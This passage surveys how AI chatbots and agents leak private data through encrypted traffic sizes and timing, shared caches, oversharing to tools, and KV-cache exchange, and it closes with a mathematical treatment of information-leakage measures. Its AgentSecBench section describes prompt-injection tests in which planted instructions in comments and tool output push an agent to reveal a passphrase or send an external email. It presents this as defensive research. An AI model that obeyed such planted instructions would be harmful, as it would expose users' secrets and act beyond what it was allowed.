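A provider's fix may not reach the user. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted AI services into seven common arrangements and found full defences in only one, the chat sites that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. Programs that call the same companies' models through an API (the interface for software) got weaker protection, mostly from grouping a few tokens in each packet.

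The weak point is the app between the provider and the user. It receives padded or grouped text from the provider, decrypts it, and often streams it to its own users one token at a time. In a test using multiple-choice medical questions in ten categories, someone watching GPT-4o's API traffic directly could identify the category 73 percent of the time. For a chatbot built on a GPT model with a popular web framework, the figure was 92 percent.

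The clinic has the same problem. Its host may pad every message it sends to the router, but the man in the waiting room records only the new messages that the router sends to the tablet. The router's software determines whether these messages keep the padding, and the host cannot check whether they do.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to recover whole conversations. Their attacker signs up for the same app, asks it thousands of likely questions and stores the traffic that each produces. When he records the traffic from a stranger's conversation, he looks up the stored conversations with the most similar traffic and has a language model write a candidate that fits the recorded sizes. He sends the candidate to the app, compares the new traffic with the recording and improves his guess. The researchers report recovering an average of about 70 percent of the information in each conversation.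 However, the app's questions followed a fixed template, so the attacker already knew much of what he was trying to recover. He would have a similar advantage with a medical intake form, but not with the patient's free question about lithium.

### What an agent's traffic adds

Agents produce more traffic than chatbots because they call models repeatedly, search the web and open pages. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents AgentPrint, an attack that identifies which agent someone is using. The attacker has each agent write typical requests for itself, records the traffic those requests produce and trains a classifier on it. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), AgentPrint reaches an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Knowing which agent someone uses can reveal sensitive information. For example, an observer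 who sees someone open a divorce advice agent every evening may infer that the person is considering a divorce.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as medical questions, contract analysis and bug fixing. A classifier correctly identified the kind of task from the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model about 85 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. With traffic from only one agent, it was right 67 to 78 percent of the time, depending on how the team was organised. After the researchers removed all information about packet and message sizes, the classifier was still right 54 to 59 percent of the time based on timing, so padding alone would not hide what the agents were doing.

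These numbers come from conditions that favour the attacker. All the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server, and the researchers captured the traffic there, before any real network could disturb it. Accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent when a classifier trained on teams with a central planner was tested on teams without one, or vice versa.

In a check on chatbots with six categories of prompt, the same paper found that the size of the request alone gave the right category 52 percent of the time, because some kinds of question are longer. A classifier given only the answers was right 67 percent of the time, so the answers leak information of their own.

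Running the model on one's own machines, as Moore advises, keeps its answers off the network, but an agent still has to visit websites. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) describes an observer who sees only which domains such an agent contacts. If a research assistant opens a pregnancy charity, a psychiatric association and a database of drug side effects within a minute, the observer can nearly work out the user's question. Over several sessions, the domains can also reveal lasting traits of the user.

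Employers are also interested in these techniques. *ANT* (2026) is a dataset of 276,417 network flows from agents, intended to help organisations find out what agents on their networks are doing without reading the content of their messages. A method that lets a hospital find unapproved agents would work equally well for an Internet provider.

### Shared prompt caches

Some timing leaks can be exploited without observing another customer's network traffic. A model must process the whole prompt before it answers, and many hosts cache this work. If a later prompt begins with the same words, the host reuses the saved part and the answer starts sooner. When customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess at how another's prompt begins and time the first token. A quick reply suggests that someone recently sent those words. McDonald and Bar Or credit Zheng and colleagues (2024) with demonstrating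 such an attack.

A host can prevent this by giving each account its own cache. But the clinic's host sees only the router's account, so all the router's customers might still share one cache.

Another remedy is to delay fast replies until they look like slow ones. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes such a defence, explains that a host can't just hold back the first token, because the model keeps generating during the delay and the tokens that pile up disrupt the stream's timing. Mirage instead delays every token by the same amount. To spare ordinary customers the delay, it does this only once an account's requests start to look like probes.

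The exemption leaves a gap. *Isonomy* (2026), which offers a rival defence, reports that Mirage's delays reduced the leak from later probes to the level of noise, but that each account's first probe still leaked well above that level. An attacker with many accounts would have many first probes. Delaying every reply would close the gap but add an average of 1.6 seconds before the first token.

Speculative decoding can also leak stored text to other customers if it draws its guesses from a store of earlier text. Wei and colleagues acted as an ordinary user and noted which words arrived in groups, since those words had to be in the store. In three hours they extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences from a store built from 120,000 conversations.

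### What the defences hide and cost

The table compares five ways of disguising a stream. The precision-recall scores come from McDonald and Bar Or and are all for GPT-4o-mini, a model on which defences worked unusually badly. The figures for fixed-size packets come from Wei and colleagues.

| Defence | What it hides | Cost | Leakage that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | The exact size of each message | Some bandwidth | Score fell from 97.5 to 92.9 percent |
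| Fixed-size packets | All differences in packet size | 230 times as many bytes of text | Attack on sizes fell to chance; timing remains |
| Batches of five tokens | Single tokens and most gaps | A wait for each batch | Score fell from 98.2 to 94.8 percent |
| Dummy packets | Which packets carry text | Two to three times the traffic | Score fell from 98.1 to 93.3 percent |
| Constant-rate sending | Sizes and gaps | Steady traffic and some delay | Not measured |

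OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral chose random padding as their fix. It adds little overhead, and software that doesn't recognize the extra field can ignore it. However, the random noise partly cancels out over a long answer, and padding doesn't change the timing of messages. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its own service. The base-rate formula makes this plausible when the observer is watching a whole country's traffic, because even a small rise in false alarms ruins precision when irrelevant conversations outnumber relevant ones ten thousand to one. It's less reassuring when the observer has a short list of suspects.

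Heavier random padding gives more protection. When Wei and colleagues added up to 48 random bytes to each packet, their attack's accuracy fell nearly to chance for two kinds of speculative decoding. For a third kind, which takes its guesses from stored text, the attack still identified 27 to 34 percent of the questions. The padding increased the size of the text in each packet five- to eightfold.

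Batching works better on most models than the table suggests. McDonald and Bar Or found that sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested, but they could not explain why batching was less effective on GPT-4o-mini. Results also vary with the type of speculative decoding. Sending the output of 20 decoding steps at once cut the accuracy of Wei and colleagues' attack from 65 to 9 percent in one case but only from 100 to 52 percent in another.

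Fixed-size packets increase total traffic much less than the 230-fold increase in the text alone, which is about four bytes per token. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's API sends about 264 bytes of fixed data with every token. Padding the text to 1,024 bytes would therefore increase such a message from about 268 bytes to 1,288, less than fivefold. At 20 tokens a second, the stream would still need much less bandwidth than a video call.

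Even when all packets are the same size, an observer can see when the model speeds up and how long the answer is. Sending packets at a constant rate, with filler when the model has nothing to send, hides the changes in speed. The length of the answer remains visible unless the filler continues after the answer ends. Hiding whether anyone has asked a question at all requires a stream that never stops, which at the rate above uses more than two gigabytes a day for every connected tablet.

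Microsoft also suggests that worried users avoid untrusted networks or use a VPN, a service that carries all of a device's traffic through one encrypted tunnel. A VPN would stop the man with the laptop from seeing which services the tablet contacts. But the tunnel mostly preserves the sizes of messages and the gaps between them, and the VPN company can watch the traffic as it leaves the tunnel.

The clinic could also turn streaming off, which Microsoft recommends too. The patient would then wait for the complete answer, and the man would see one block of data instead of hundreds of small messages. He would still learn roughly how long the answer was. In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, the total volume of the answer alone identified the right one of six prompt categories 37 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance.

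## What agents disclose to tools and to other agents

An AI agent often sends its recipients more information than they need. Padding and steady sending rates don't prevent this, because they only hide a message from people who watch the connection.

### One request, three recipients

Suppose the clinic connects its assistant to two more services. One is a tool server (a program that offers AI agents functions such as database lookups) run by a company that checks combinations of medicines. The other is the hospital's booking agent, which can move appointments. When the patient asks whether to stop her lithium before Thursday, the assistant searches the web, checks her medicines and requests an earlier appointment.

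| Recipient | What it needs | What a careless assistant sends |
|---|---|---|
| Search company | "lithium first trimester" | Her question, word for word |
| Medicine checker | The names of her medicines and that she is pregnant | Her full medication record, with her age and dates |
| Booking agent | Her name, the type of appointment and how soon | The whole conversation, including the search results |

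The language model writes each tool call from everything in its context, including the patient's record, and a free-text field will accept any of it. Developers also have a reason to forward whole conversations to a second agent, because it is less likely to misunderstand the task if it has the full background.

### Prompts in other people's search reports

In September 2025, website owners began to find odd entries in Google Search Console, a tool that shows them which searches led people to their pages. The entries looked like requests for a chatbot's help with relationship or business problems, and some were more than 300 characters long, according to Slashdot's *Did ChatGPT Conversations Leak... Into Google Search Console Results?*

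Jacobs, in *A ChatGPT glitch just leaked private prompts into Google Search Console*, describes how two consultants, Jason Packer and Slobodan Manić, traced the leaked prompts. One version of ChatGPT's page had a setting that made the chatbot search the web for nearly every prompt. A bug apparently also put the page's own web address in front of the user's words. Google split that address into "openai", "index" and "chatgpt", so the owners of sites that ranked highly for those words saw the whole query, including the prompt, in their Search Console reports.

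Packer inferred that ChatGPT was sending prompts directly to Google's public search, because queries sent through a private channel would not have appeared in Search Console. OpenAI has not confirmed this. heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* reports that OpenAI said only that it had fixed an error. According to Jacobs, OpenAI said a glitch had briefly affected a small number of searches but did not say how many. The users had not clicked a "share" button, and they could not remove the entries.

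The prompts reached website owners because of the bug. If Packer is right, Google would have received them even without it. A short query written for the search engine would have exposed much less to both Google and the website owners.

User text can also reach site owners when the systems involved work as intended. Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, treats each follow-up message as a new query. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Conversations Leaking Into Your Search Console* describes a site owner who found entries such as "Yes go on." in her Search Console report, and Google confirmed that the report includes AI Mode data.

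### Noninterference and permitted disclosure

The strictest standard for what a recipient may learn is noninterference, which requires that changing the secret does not change what the observer sees. If *S* is the secret and *V* is everything the observer sees, then for any two possible secrets *s* and *s′*,

P(*V* = *v* | *S* = *s*) = P(*V* = *v* | *S* = *s′*) for every *v*.

The condition compares probabilities because a language model may word the same request differently each time.

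A search company can't be much use to the clinic under this rule, because it would have to receive the same query whether the patient asked about lithium or acne. The assistant's decision to search at all could not depend on her question either.

A useful agent therefore needs a permitted disclosure, *L*(*s*), which is the stated part of the secret *s* that the recipient may learn. The condition then applies only to pairs of secrets for which *L*(*s*) = *L*(*s′*). For the search company, *L* might be the drug and the trimester. If one woman on lithium is eleven weeks pregnant with an appointment on Thursday, and another is nine weeks pregnant with no appointment, the search company must not be able to tell their queries apart. For the booking agent, *L* might be the patient's name, the type of appointment and the urgency. Two questions from the same patient about different drugs should then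 produce the same request if both call for an urgent medicines review.

The difficulty now is choosing *L*. A clinic that lets *L* include the whole conversation meets the condition but protects nothing. Even a narrow *L* can reveal a lot to an observer with a good prior. If the booking agent's operator knows that this clinic orders urgent reviews for only two drugs, it can infer from the word "urgent" that the patient has been prescribed one of them.

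*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) adapts noninterference to agents. Its main definition varies the untrusted text that the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's reply, rather than the secret. With the user's instruction and the permitted disclosure held fixed, it requires that the probability of a forbidden output change by at most a small amount, ε. An outsider can use untrusted text to instruct an agent to reveal a secret, an attack known as prompt injection. A separate definition covers how much the agent's response reveals about the secret beyond the permitted part.

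### Six defences in AgentSecBench

The benchmark has three tests. In the confidentiality test, a user asks for a summary of one customer's notes. The agent's context also contains another customer's record with a random passphrase, and a comment with an instruction to reveal it. In the second test, a tool's output includes an instruction to choose a forbidden action, such as sending an external email. In the third, a document's footer includes an instruction to print a marker.

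Alpay and Alpay wrote eight tasks for each test and paired each task with a harmless version. They ran both versions on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with no defence and with each of five kinds of defence, for a total of 576 runs. The table shows counts calculated from their rates for the first two tests.

| Defence | What it does | Revealed the passphrase | Chose the forbidden action |
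|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 3 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Delimiters | Marks untrusted text as data | 9 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Filter | Replaces suspicious lines | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Provenance gate | Removes other customers' secrets | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Tool gate | Removes the names of forbidden tools | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Combined | Applies all of these | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The footer attack hardly ever worked, with or without a defence. It succeeded in one of 96 runs.

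Delimiters left the passphrase in the model's input and relied on the model to ignore it. The leak rate rose, although with so few runs a gap that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. The provenance gate's leak rate of zero is more reliable than a sample of 16 would normally allow, because the model never received the random passphrase and was very unlikely to guess it.

The benchmark counts only exact copies, so it would miss a paraphrased secret. Its records also carry clean labels that the gate can use to identify whose data they contain, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that real documents may mix permitted and forbidden material. The agent in the test had no use for the passphrase, so the gate could remove it without harming the summary, but the clinic's assistant can't look up advice on lithium if a gate has removed the word "lithium".

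### What agent protocols leave open

Louck and colleagues compared three protocols that agents use to exchange tasks: Google's A2A; ACP, which the Linux Foundation hosts; and CORAL, which handles payments on a blockchain. They tested software for ACP and CORAL but assessed A2A from published work. Their findings describe the protocols as of November 2025.

A2A, ACP and CORAL can all encrypt messages in transit and check an agent's identity. A2A uses TLS 1.3 and access tokens. ACP also uses tokens, with optional certificates on both sides and optional signatures on parts of a message. Louck and colleagues list CORAL as having end-to-end encryption and using blockchain wallets to identify agents, but they found in tests that its public software failed to authenticate and authorise agents properly at one of its gateways. ACP had integrity and confidentiality flaws when developers left out the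 optional signatures.

The protocols do much less to limit what an agent may see. A token could let a travel agent see only when its user is free, or it could give it access to the full calendar, including medical appointments. A2A often uses such broad permissions. ACP ties tokens to particular operations, though several attachments in one request may share a permission.

User consent has similar gaps. A2A had no explicit way to ask for it. ACP obtained consent for a whole session rather than for each item. CORAL recorded consent to payments but often treated the original request as consent to share documents too. Even a perfectly secure protocol will deliver the whole conversation to the booking agent if the clinic's assistant puts it in the message.

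### Agents that share their internal state

A developer can at least read the text that agents exchange. In some newer systems, one agent instead passes another its model's KV cache, and the second agent continues from there without reading the text. The cache is the saved computation that hosts reuse when two prompts begin the same way. It holds two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, for each token.

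*LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) found that passing a cache from one agent to another was about four times as fast as exchanging text. But the cache can contain traces of everything the first agent read, including details it would never have put in a message. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent text, carry a similar risk.

Asif and colleagues assume an observer who sees the caches on one link or on every link, perhaps through a log or a compromised agent. The observer knows the model family but not the secret inputs, and trains a second neural network, the decoder, to reconstruct those inputs from the caches. Leakage is the improvement the caches make possible:

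leakage = *L*prior − *L*rec.

Each term is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the true secret, so a higher value means a worse guess. *L*prior is the best possible score without the caches, and *L*rec is the decoder's score with them. If the two are equal, the caches did not improve the decoder's guesses. The researchers also report an attack success rate, the share of cases in which a language model judged that the reconstruction meant the same as the secret.

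Their defence, LCGuard, is a small trained module that alters each cache before an agent sends it. Training alternates between two steps. First the decoder gets better at recovering secrets, and then the module adjusts to minimise

*L*task − β *L*rec,

where *L*task measures errors on the agents' task and β sets the weight given to privacy. After training, the developers discard the decoder and keep the module.

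In one test, four agents based on the model Qwen3-4B worked in sequence on PrivacyLens, a privacy benchmark. The decoder's attack succeeded 87 percent of the time with unprotected caches. LCGuard reduced that to 22 percent and lowered the agents' helpfulness score from 0.78 to 0.71. Adding random noise to the caches reduced the attack's success rate to 33 percent but cut helpfulness to 0.29. With PrivAct, which trains agents to keep secrets out of their written output, the attack still succeeded 85 percent of the time because PrivAct did not change the caches.

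Asif and colleagues also trained a version that protects each link separately, and the attack succeeded against it 26 percent of the time. They attribute the difference from the full version to secrets that become easier to recover when an observer combines several caches. But by default the full version also gave privacy twice the weight (β = 0.5 instead of 0.25), which could explain some or all of the difference. In a separate test, raising β from 0.5 to 2 cut the attack's success rate from 27 to about 20 percent and helpfulness from 0.70 to 0.54.

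All these figures depend on the decoder. Three decoders of increasing size, tested against the same defence, had success rates of 28.5, 32 and 36.5 percent. The largest had only four layers, and an attacker could instead fine-tune a full language model to read the altered caches. The measured leakage is therefore a minimum, because a better decoder could recover more.

The module's design is another reason for caution, because it adds a correction to the original cache instead of replacing it. Only the correction passes through the narrow middle layer, which is supposed to limit how much information gets through. If the correction changes slowly enough as the cache changes, anyone who obtains the module's weights can undo the addition and recover the original cache. Asif and colleagues' observer knows the model family, but they do not say that it has those weights.

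### Sending less

Data minimisation means giving each recipient only what it needs for its task. The clinic could do this in three ways, and each would make the assistant less useful in some respect.

An assistant could send its requests in a fixed format instead of free text. Suppose a booking request contains only the patient's name and one choice from each of three menus: 12 reasons for the visit, three levels of urgency and five weekdays. Only 180 requests are then possible for any patient, so each one can carry at most about 7.5 bits of information besides her name. This limit holds even if a prompt injection takes control of the assistant, although an attacker could still spread a ten-digit phone number over five requests. But the form has no place for anything its designers didn't foresee, such as the patient's remark that she ended up in hospital the last time she stopped taking lithium.

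Redaction still sends free text, but removes or blurs details first. "Eleven weeks" can become "first trimester", and "Thursday" can be removed because the search company doesn't need it. In AgentSecBench, the provenance gate left the usefulness score at 0.361 out of 1, the same as with no defence, while the combined defence lowered it to 0.335. Those scores count expected words in the answers, and the secrets were irrelevant to the tasks, so redaction would probably reduce usefulness more in a clinic.

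A second check on outgoing messages can catch some of the secrets that redaction misses. In a simplified form of Alpay and Alpay's analysis, the risk of a leak is at most *q* × *p* × *r*, where *q* is the chance that redaction misses a secret, *p* is the chance that the agent then repeats it, and *r* is the chance that the second check misses it too. With values of 5, 50 and 10 percent, the risk is at most 0.25 percent. *r* must be estimated from secrets that redaction missed. If redaction and the second check look for the same patterns, they will miss the same secrets, so *r* will be close to 1 and the second check will add almost nothing.

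The clinic could also use one agent to read the patient's record and fill in the booking form, and another to search the web without access to the record. If a malicious web page contained instructions to reveal the record, the searching agent couldn't follow them because it wouldn't have the record. This takes more calls to the model, and the searching agent might miss a warning for patients with kidney disease because it can't see that the patient has the disease. If both agents reach their models through the same router, the router still receives the record and the searches under one account.

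## How leakage is measured

The clinic's booking form limits each request to about 7.5 bits of information, while the attack on LCGuard's altered caches succeeded 22 percent of the time. Both numbers describe leakage, but they measure different things and depend on different assumptions about the observer.

### The observer's view as a channel

Researchers who study quantitative information flow, or how much a system reveals, model the system as a channel that takes in a secret *X* and produces an observation *Y*. The channel is a table with a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible observation. The entry P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the observer sees *y* when the secret is *x*, so every row adds up to 1.

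The attacker starts with a prior, and a gain function specifies how much each possible guess is worth to him. After seeing the output, he updates his prior by Bayes' rule. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) explain in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* that leakage compares what he can achieve before and after seeing the output.

Suppose the clinic's patients ask about eight topics equally often, and the assistant has one stored answer for each. After padding, the answers come in only four sizes. The man with the laptop knows the padded size of each topic's answer, but when a patient asks a question, he sees only the size of the reply.

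| Packet size | Topics with that size | Chance of seeing it | Chance of then naming the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 2 KB | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 3 KB | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 KB | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

### Average uncertainty

The oldest measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy:

H(*X*) = Σ P(*x*) log (1/P(*x*)), summed over every possible secret *x*.

With logarithms to base 2, the answer comes in bits. Eight equally likely topics have an entropy of 3 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single one out. H(*X* | *Y*) is the average entropy that remains after the observation, and mutual information is the difference:

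I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*).

A 1 KB or 2 KB packet leaves no uncertainty about the topic, a 3 KB packet leaves 1 bit, and a 4 KB packet leaves 2 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is ¼ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.25 bits, so the mutual information is 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 bits.

Mutual information is a poor guide to whether an observer can guess the secret. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Geoffrey Smith, 2009) shows this with two programs, described here for a 64-bit secret whose possible values are all equally likely. The first program prints the whole secret if its last three bits are zeros, and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints the last nine bits.

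The all-or-nothing program leaks about *k* + 0.17 bits of mutual information, or 8.17 here, and the nine-bit program leaks *k* + 1, or 9, so the nine-bit program is slightly worse by this measure. But the all-or-nothing program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, whereas someone who has seen the nine bits has only one chance in 36 quadrillion of guessing the rest. Mutual information understates this danger because it is an average, and the all-or-nothing program reveals almost nothing the other seven times. The expected number of guesses is misleading for the same reason. It is enormous for the all-or-nothing program, even though an observer's first guess is right an eighth of the time.

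### One correct guess

Smith proposed measuring the threat directly. He defined the vulnerability of a secret as the chance that an observer's best single guess is right:

V(*X*) = the largest P(*x*).

V(*X* | *Y*) is the same chance after the observation, averaged over everything the observer might see. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the improvement:

min-entropy leakage = log (V(*X* | *Y*) / V(*X*)).

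The man's chance of naming the topic starts at 1/8. After he sees the packet, it averages ⅛ × 1 + ⅛ × 1 + ¼ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = ½. That is a fourfold increase, so the leakage is 2 bits. Smith proved that if each secret always produces the same output and all secrets are equally likely, this leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Four packet sizes with two topics each would also leak 2 bits. For the 64-bit secret, the nine-bit program still leaks 9 bits by this measure, but the all-or-nothing program leaks about 61.

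The measured leakage depends on the prior. Suppose the man knows that 65 percent of patients ask about lithium, one of the four topics with a 4 KB answer, and that 5 percent ask about each of the other seven topics. The packet raises his chance of naming the topic from 65 to 80 percent, so the leakage is only 0.3 bits. He is still much more likely to name the topic than a stranger whose chance rose to one half, but he learned less from the packet because he already knew more.

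Smith also described a program that prints all but the last three bits of the secret. It leaks about 61 bits too, but it always narrows the secret to eight possible values. An observer with several guesses would prefer this program. If a wrong guess set off an alarm, he would prefer the all-or-nothing program, because he would know when he had the secret. Min-entropy leakage is about the same for both programs, so ranking them requires knowing more about what the observer is trying to do.

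### What the observer wants

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, added the observer's goal to the calculation. Their gain function *g*(*w*, *x*) gives the value of choosing *w* when the secret is *x*. The observer picks the choice with the highest expected gain, so the vulnerability before the observation is

V*g*(*X*) = the largest value, over all choices *w*, of Σ P(*x*) *g*(*w*, *x*).

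V*g*(*X* | *Y*) is the average of the same quantity after the observation, and

g-leakage = log (V*g*(*X* | *Y*) / V*g*(*X*)).

If the adversary gains 1 for guessing the exact topic and 0 for any other guess, the result is again min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions can reward a near miss, a correct part of the secret, or success within several tries. With eight equally likely topics, the same packets leak different amounts to adversaries with different goals.

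| Goal | Success before | Success after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the topic in one guess | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 bits |
| Name the topic in two guesses | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.58 bits |
| Say whether the topic is lithium | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0 bits |

The leakage is zero only for some goals. Before seeing the packet, the man's best answer is "not lithium", which is right seven times in eight. A 4 KB packet doubles the chance of lithium from 1/8 to 1/4, but "not lithium" is still his best answer, so the observation never changes his answer and the leakage is zero. For an insurer who investigates anyone with at least a 1/5 chance of taking lithium, the leakage is positive, because that packet would trigger an investigation.

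### Every goal at once

A developer seldom knows what an observer wants to find out. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, therefore let him be interested in any discrete fact *U* connected with the secret, such as a diagnosis or a password. They defined maximal leakage as the greatest improvement in his chance of guessing *U*, over every possible *U*. There is no end to the facts that might interest him, but the answer has a short formula:

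maximal leakage = log Σ (the largest P(*y* | *x*) over all possible secrets *x*), summed over every observation *y*.

For each of the four packet sizes, some topic always produces that size, so the sum is 4 and the maximal leakage is 2 bits. Seeing the packet can therefore multiply the man's chance of guessing anything by at most four. If he had one chance in a thousand of guessing the patient's diagnosis, he now has at most four in a thousand, provided that the diagnosis affects the packet size only through the topic.

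Issa and colleagues proved that maximal leakage stays the same if the observer decides what to guess after seeing the output, gets several guesses, needs only an approximate answer, or is scored by any other gain function. Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can exceed any fixed multiple of it, so multiplying mutual information by a fixed factor does not give a reliable upper bound.

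The formula for maximal leakage uses the prior only to determine which secrets are possible, not how likely each one is. A developer can therefore calculate it without knowing which secrets the observer considers more likely. But the guarantee limits only the factor by which the observer's chance of guessing the secret can grow. If that chance was already 30 percent, a limit of four doesn't prevent the observer from becoming certain, because four times 30 percent is more than 100 percent.

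Maximal leakage is also an average over observations, and Issa and colleagues assume a designer who can accept a disaster if it is rare enough. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, and a fault sends a patient's name to the wrong company once in a million requests. The rest of the time the company learns nothing. The maximal leakage is about 0.0014 bits, which is little comfort to the patient whose name went out. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) describes this weakness and favours pointwise maximal leakage, which measures one observation at a time:

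pointwise maximal leakage of *y* = log (the largest P(*x* | *y*) / P(*x*) over all possible secrets *x*).

If all the patients were equally likely beforehand, the faulty request leaks log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. In the packet example, a 1 KB or 2 KB packet leaks 3 bits, a 3 KB packet 2 bits and a 4 KB packet 1 bit. The pointwise measure gives more detail but, as *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) points out, it depends on the prior.

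Software that monitors an agent and stops it when it has leaked too much also has to measure leakage in single runs. For a single run, subtracting the entropy after an observation from the entropy before it can give absurd results. Soares and colleagues discuss an example, adapted here to the clinic. Seven patients in eight ask about opening hours, and one in sixteen asks about each of two drugs. The man sees a packet that is too large to be about opening hours. His entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so the calculated leakage is −0.33 bits, even though he has just learned that the patient asked about a drug. Soares and colleagues avoid such results by scoring the attacker's guess against the best available account of the truth, rather than against the belief that guided the guess.

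### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a limit on the channel itself. A randomised system *M* satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two inputs *x* and *x′* that differ in one protected item, and for any set *S* of outputs,

P(*M*(*x*) is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*x′*) is in *S*).

Differential privacy often protects one person's record in a database. The stricter local version protects the whole input, so the inequality must hold for any two messages a person might send. A common relaxation, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the standard account.

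The definition limits how much one protected input can change the probability of anything the observer might see. It doesn't depend on a prior. When δ is zero, seeing the output can multiply or divide whatever odds the observer gave to *x* against *x′* by at most *e*^ε.

The clinic's padded answers fail this test for every ε. One topic always produces a 1 KB packet and the lithium answer never does, so no finite multiple of the second probability reaches the first. A system needs some randomness to pass. Soares and colleagues describe a program that reports whether a health database contains a case of a disease, and gives the correct answer two times in three. A "yes" is twice as likely if there is a case as if there is none, so *e*^ε = 2 and ε is about 0.69. The program's maximal leakage is log (⅔ + ⅔), or about 0.42 bits. Local differential privacy always limits maximal leakage too, although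 Issa and colleagues note that some researchers consider it too pessimistic.

| Measure | Question it answers | Packet example | Holds for every prior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | How far does average uncertainty fall? | 1.75 bits | No |
| Min-entropy leakage | How much better is one guess? | 2 bits | No |
| g-leakage | How much better can the observer do at a given goal? | 0 to 2 bits for the three goals | No |
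| Maximal leakage | How much better can he do at any goal? | 2 bits | Yes, for a fixed set of possible secrets |
| Differential privacy | How far can one input change the odds of any output? | No finite ε | Yes |

These measures represent an adversary's strength through his knowledge (the prior), his goal (the gain function) and what he can observe (the channel). The clinic's router reads the text, so its channel differs from that of the man with the laptop. The router observes something different for each of the eight topics, so its min-entropy leakage is the full 3 bits.

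If two observers collude, the channel's output is the pair of their observations, which can reveal more than the two observations do separately. Suppose the clinic numbers the topics from 0 to 7, sends one company a random number in that range, and sends another the sum of that number and the topic, subtracting 8 if the sum exceeds 7. Neither company learns anything about the topic on its own, but they can work it out by combining their numbers.

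### Repeated observations

Using a measurement of one message to estimate the leakage from a year of messages requires a rule for combining the leakage from each. For differential privacy, the simplest rule is basic composition. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) states that *k* systems that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy together satisfy (*k*ε, *k*δ)-differential privacy.

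Suppose someone asks the health database the same question ten times, and the program chooses again each time whether to lie. The combined ε is 6.9, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 1,024. Ten "yes" answers would change the odds by that much, since each one doubles them. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the total ε to a budget. A designer who uses more ε on one part of a system gets more accurate results there but has less left for the rest.

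The worst case seldom happens over many queries, so a small δ permits a better bound. Adam Smith (2025), in *Lecture 10*, of a course on privacy, shows that ε then grows only with the square root of the number of queries. The usual formula for this advanced composition, with a starting δ of zero, is

total ε = ε √(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(*e*^ε − 1).

For a thousand queries with an ε of 0.01 each, basic composition gives a total ε of 10. Advanced composition gives about 1.8, with a δ of one in a million.

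When secrets are independent of each other and each affects only its own observation, the total maximal leakage is the sum of the individual leakages. For example, twenty patients with unrelated questions leak 40 bits in total if each leaks 2. The total is harder to predict when the same secret is observed repeatedly. With *m* possible outputs each time, *k* observations leak at most *k* log *m* bits, but they may leak much less.

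Geoffrey Smith compared two ways of attacking a stored number, such as a four-digit PIN. By his measure, testing whether the PIN equals a guess leaks 1 bit, and so does testing whether it is larger than a chosen number, because each test has two possible answers. Ten equality tests divide the 10,000 PINs into 11 groups, so the attacker's chance of then naming the PIN is 11 in 10,000. Ten well-chosen size comparisons divide them into 1,024 groups and raise the chance to about 10 percent. A developer who knows only how much one observation leaks has to assume that repeated observations could help the attacker as much as the size comparisons do.

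### Observers with limited computers

Neither the channel nor any of these measures accounts for computing power. Smith says explicitly that his approach is worst-case, in that it assumes the adversary can work out everything an observation implies, however long that takes. A guarantee made under this assumption is information-theoretic, meaning that it holds against any present or future computer.

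By this standard, ordinary encryption leaks nearly everything, because an adversary with unlimited computing power could try every key. The packet example gives only 1.75 bits because its channel includes only packet sizes, which assumes that encryption hides the rest. That assumption rests on a computational guarantee, which holds only against an adversary with limited time and only while nobody finds a faster way to break the cipher.

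Cryptographers make such guarantees precise with a simulator. First they declare a leakage function *L*(*x*), which lists what the observer may learn about the input *x*. For the man with the laptop, that might be the sizes, times and addresses of the packets. Then they describe an efficient program, the simulator, that receives only *L*(*x*) and has to fake everything the observer would see. In this case it could encrypt a string of zeros of the right length. The system is secure if no efficient test can tell the fake from the real thing, except with negligible probability:

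View(*x*) ≈ Simulator(*L*(*x*)).

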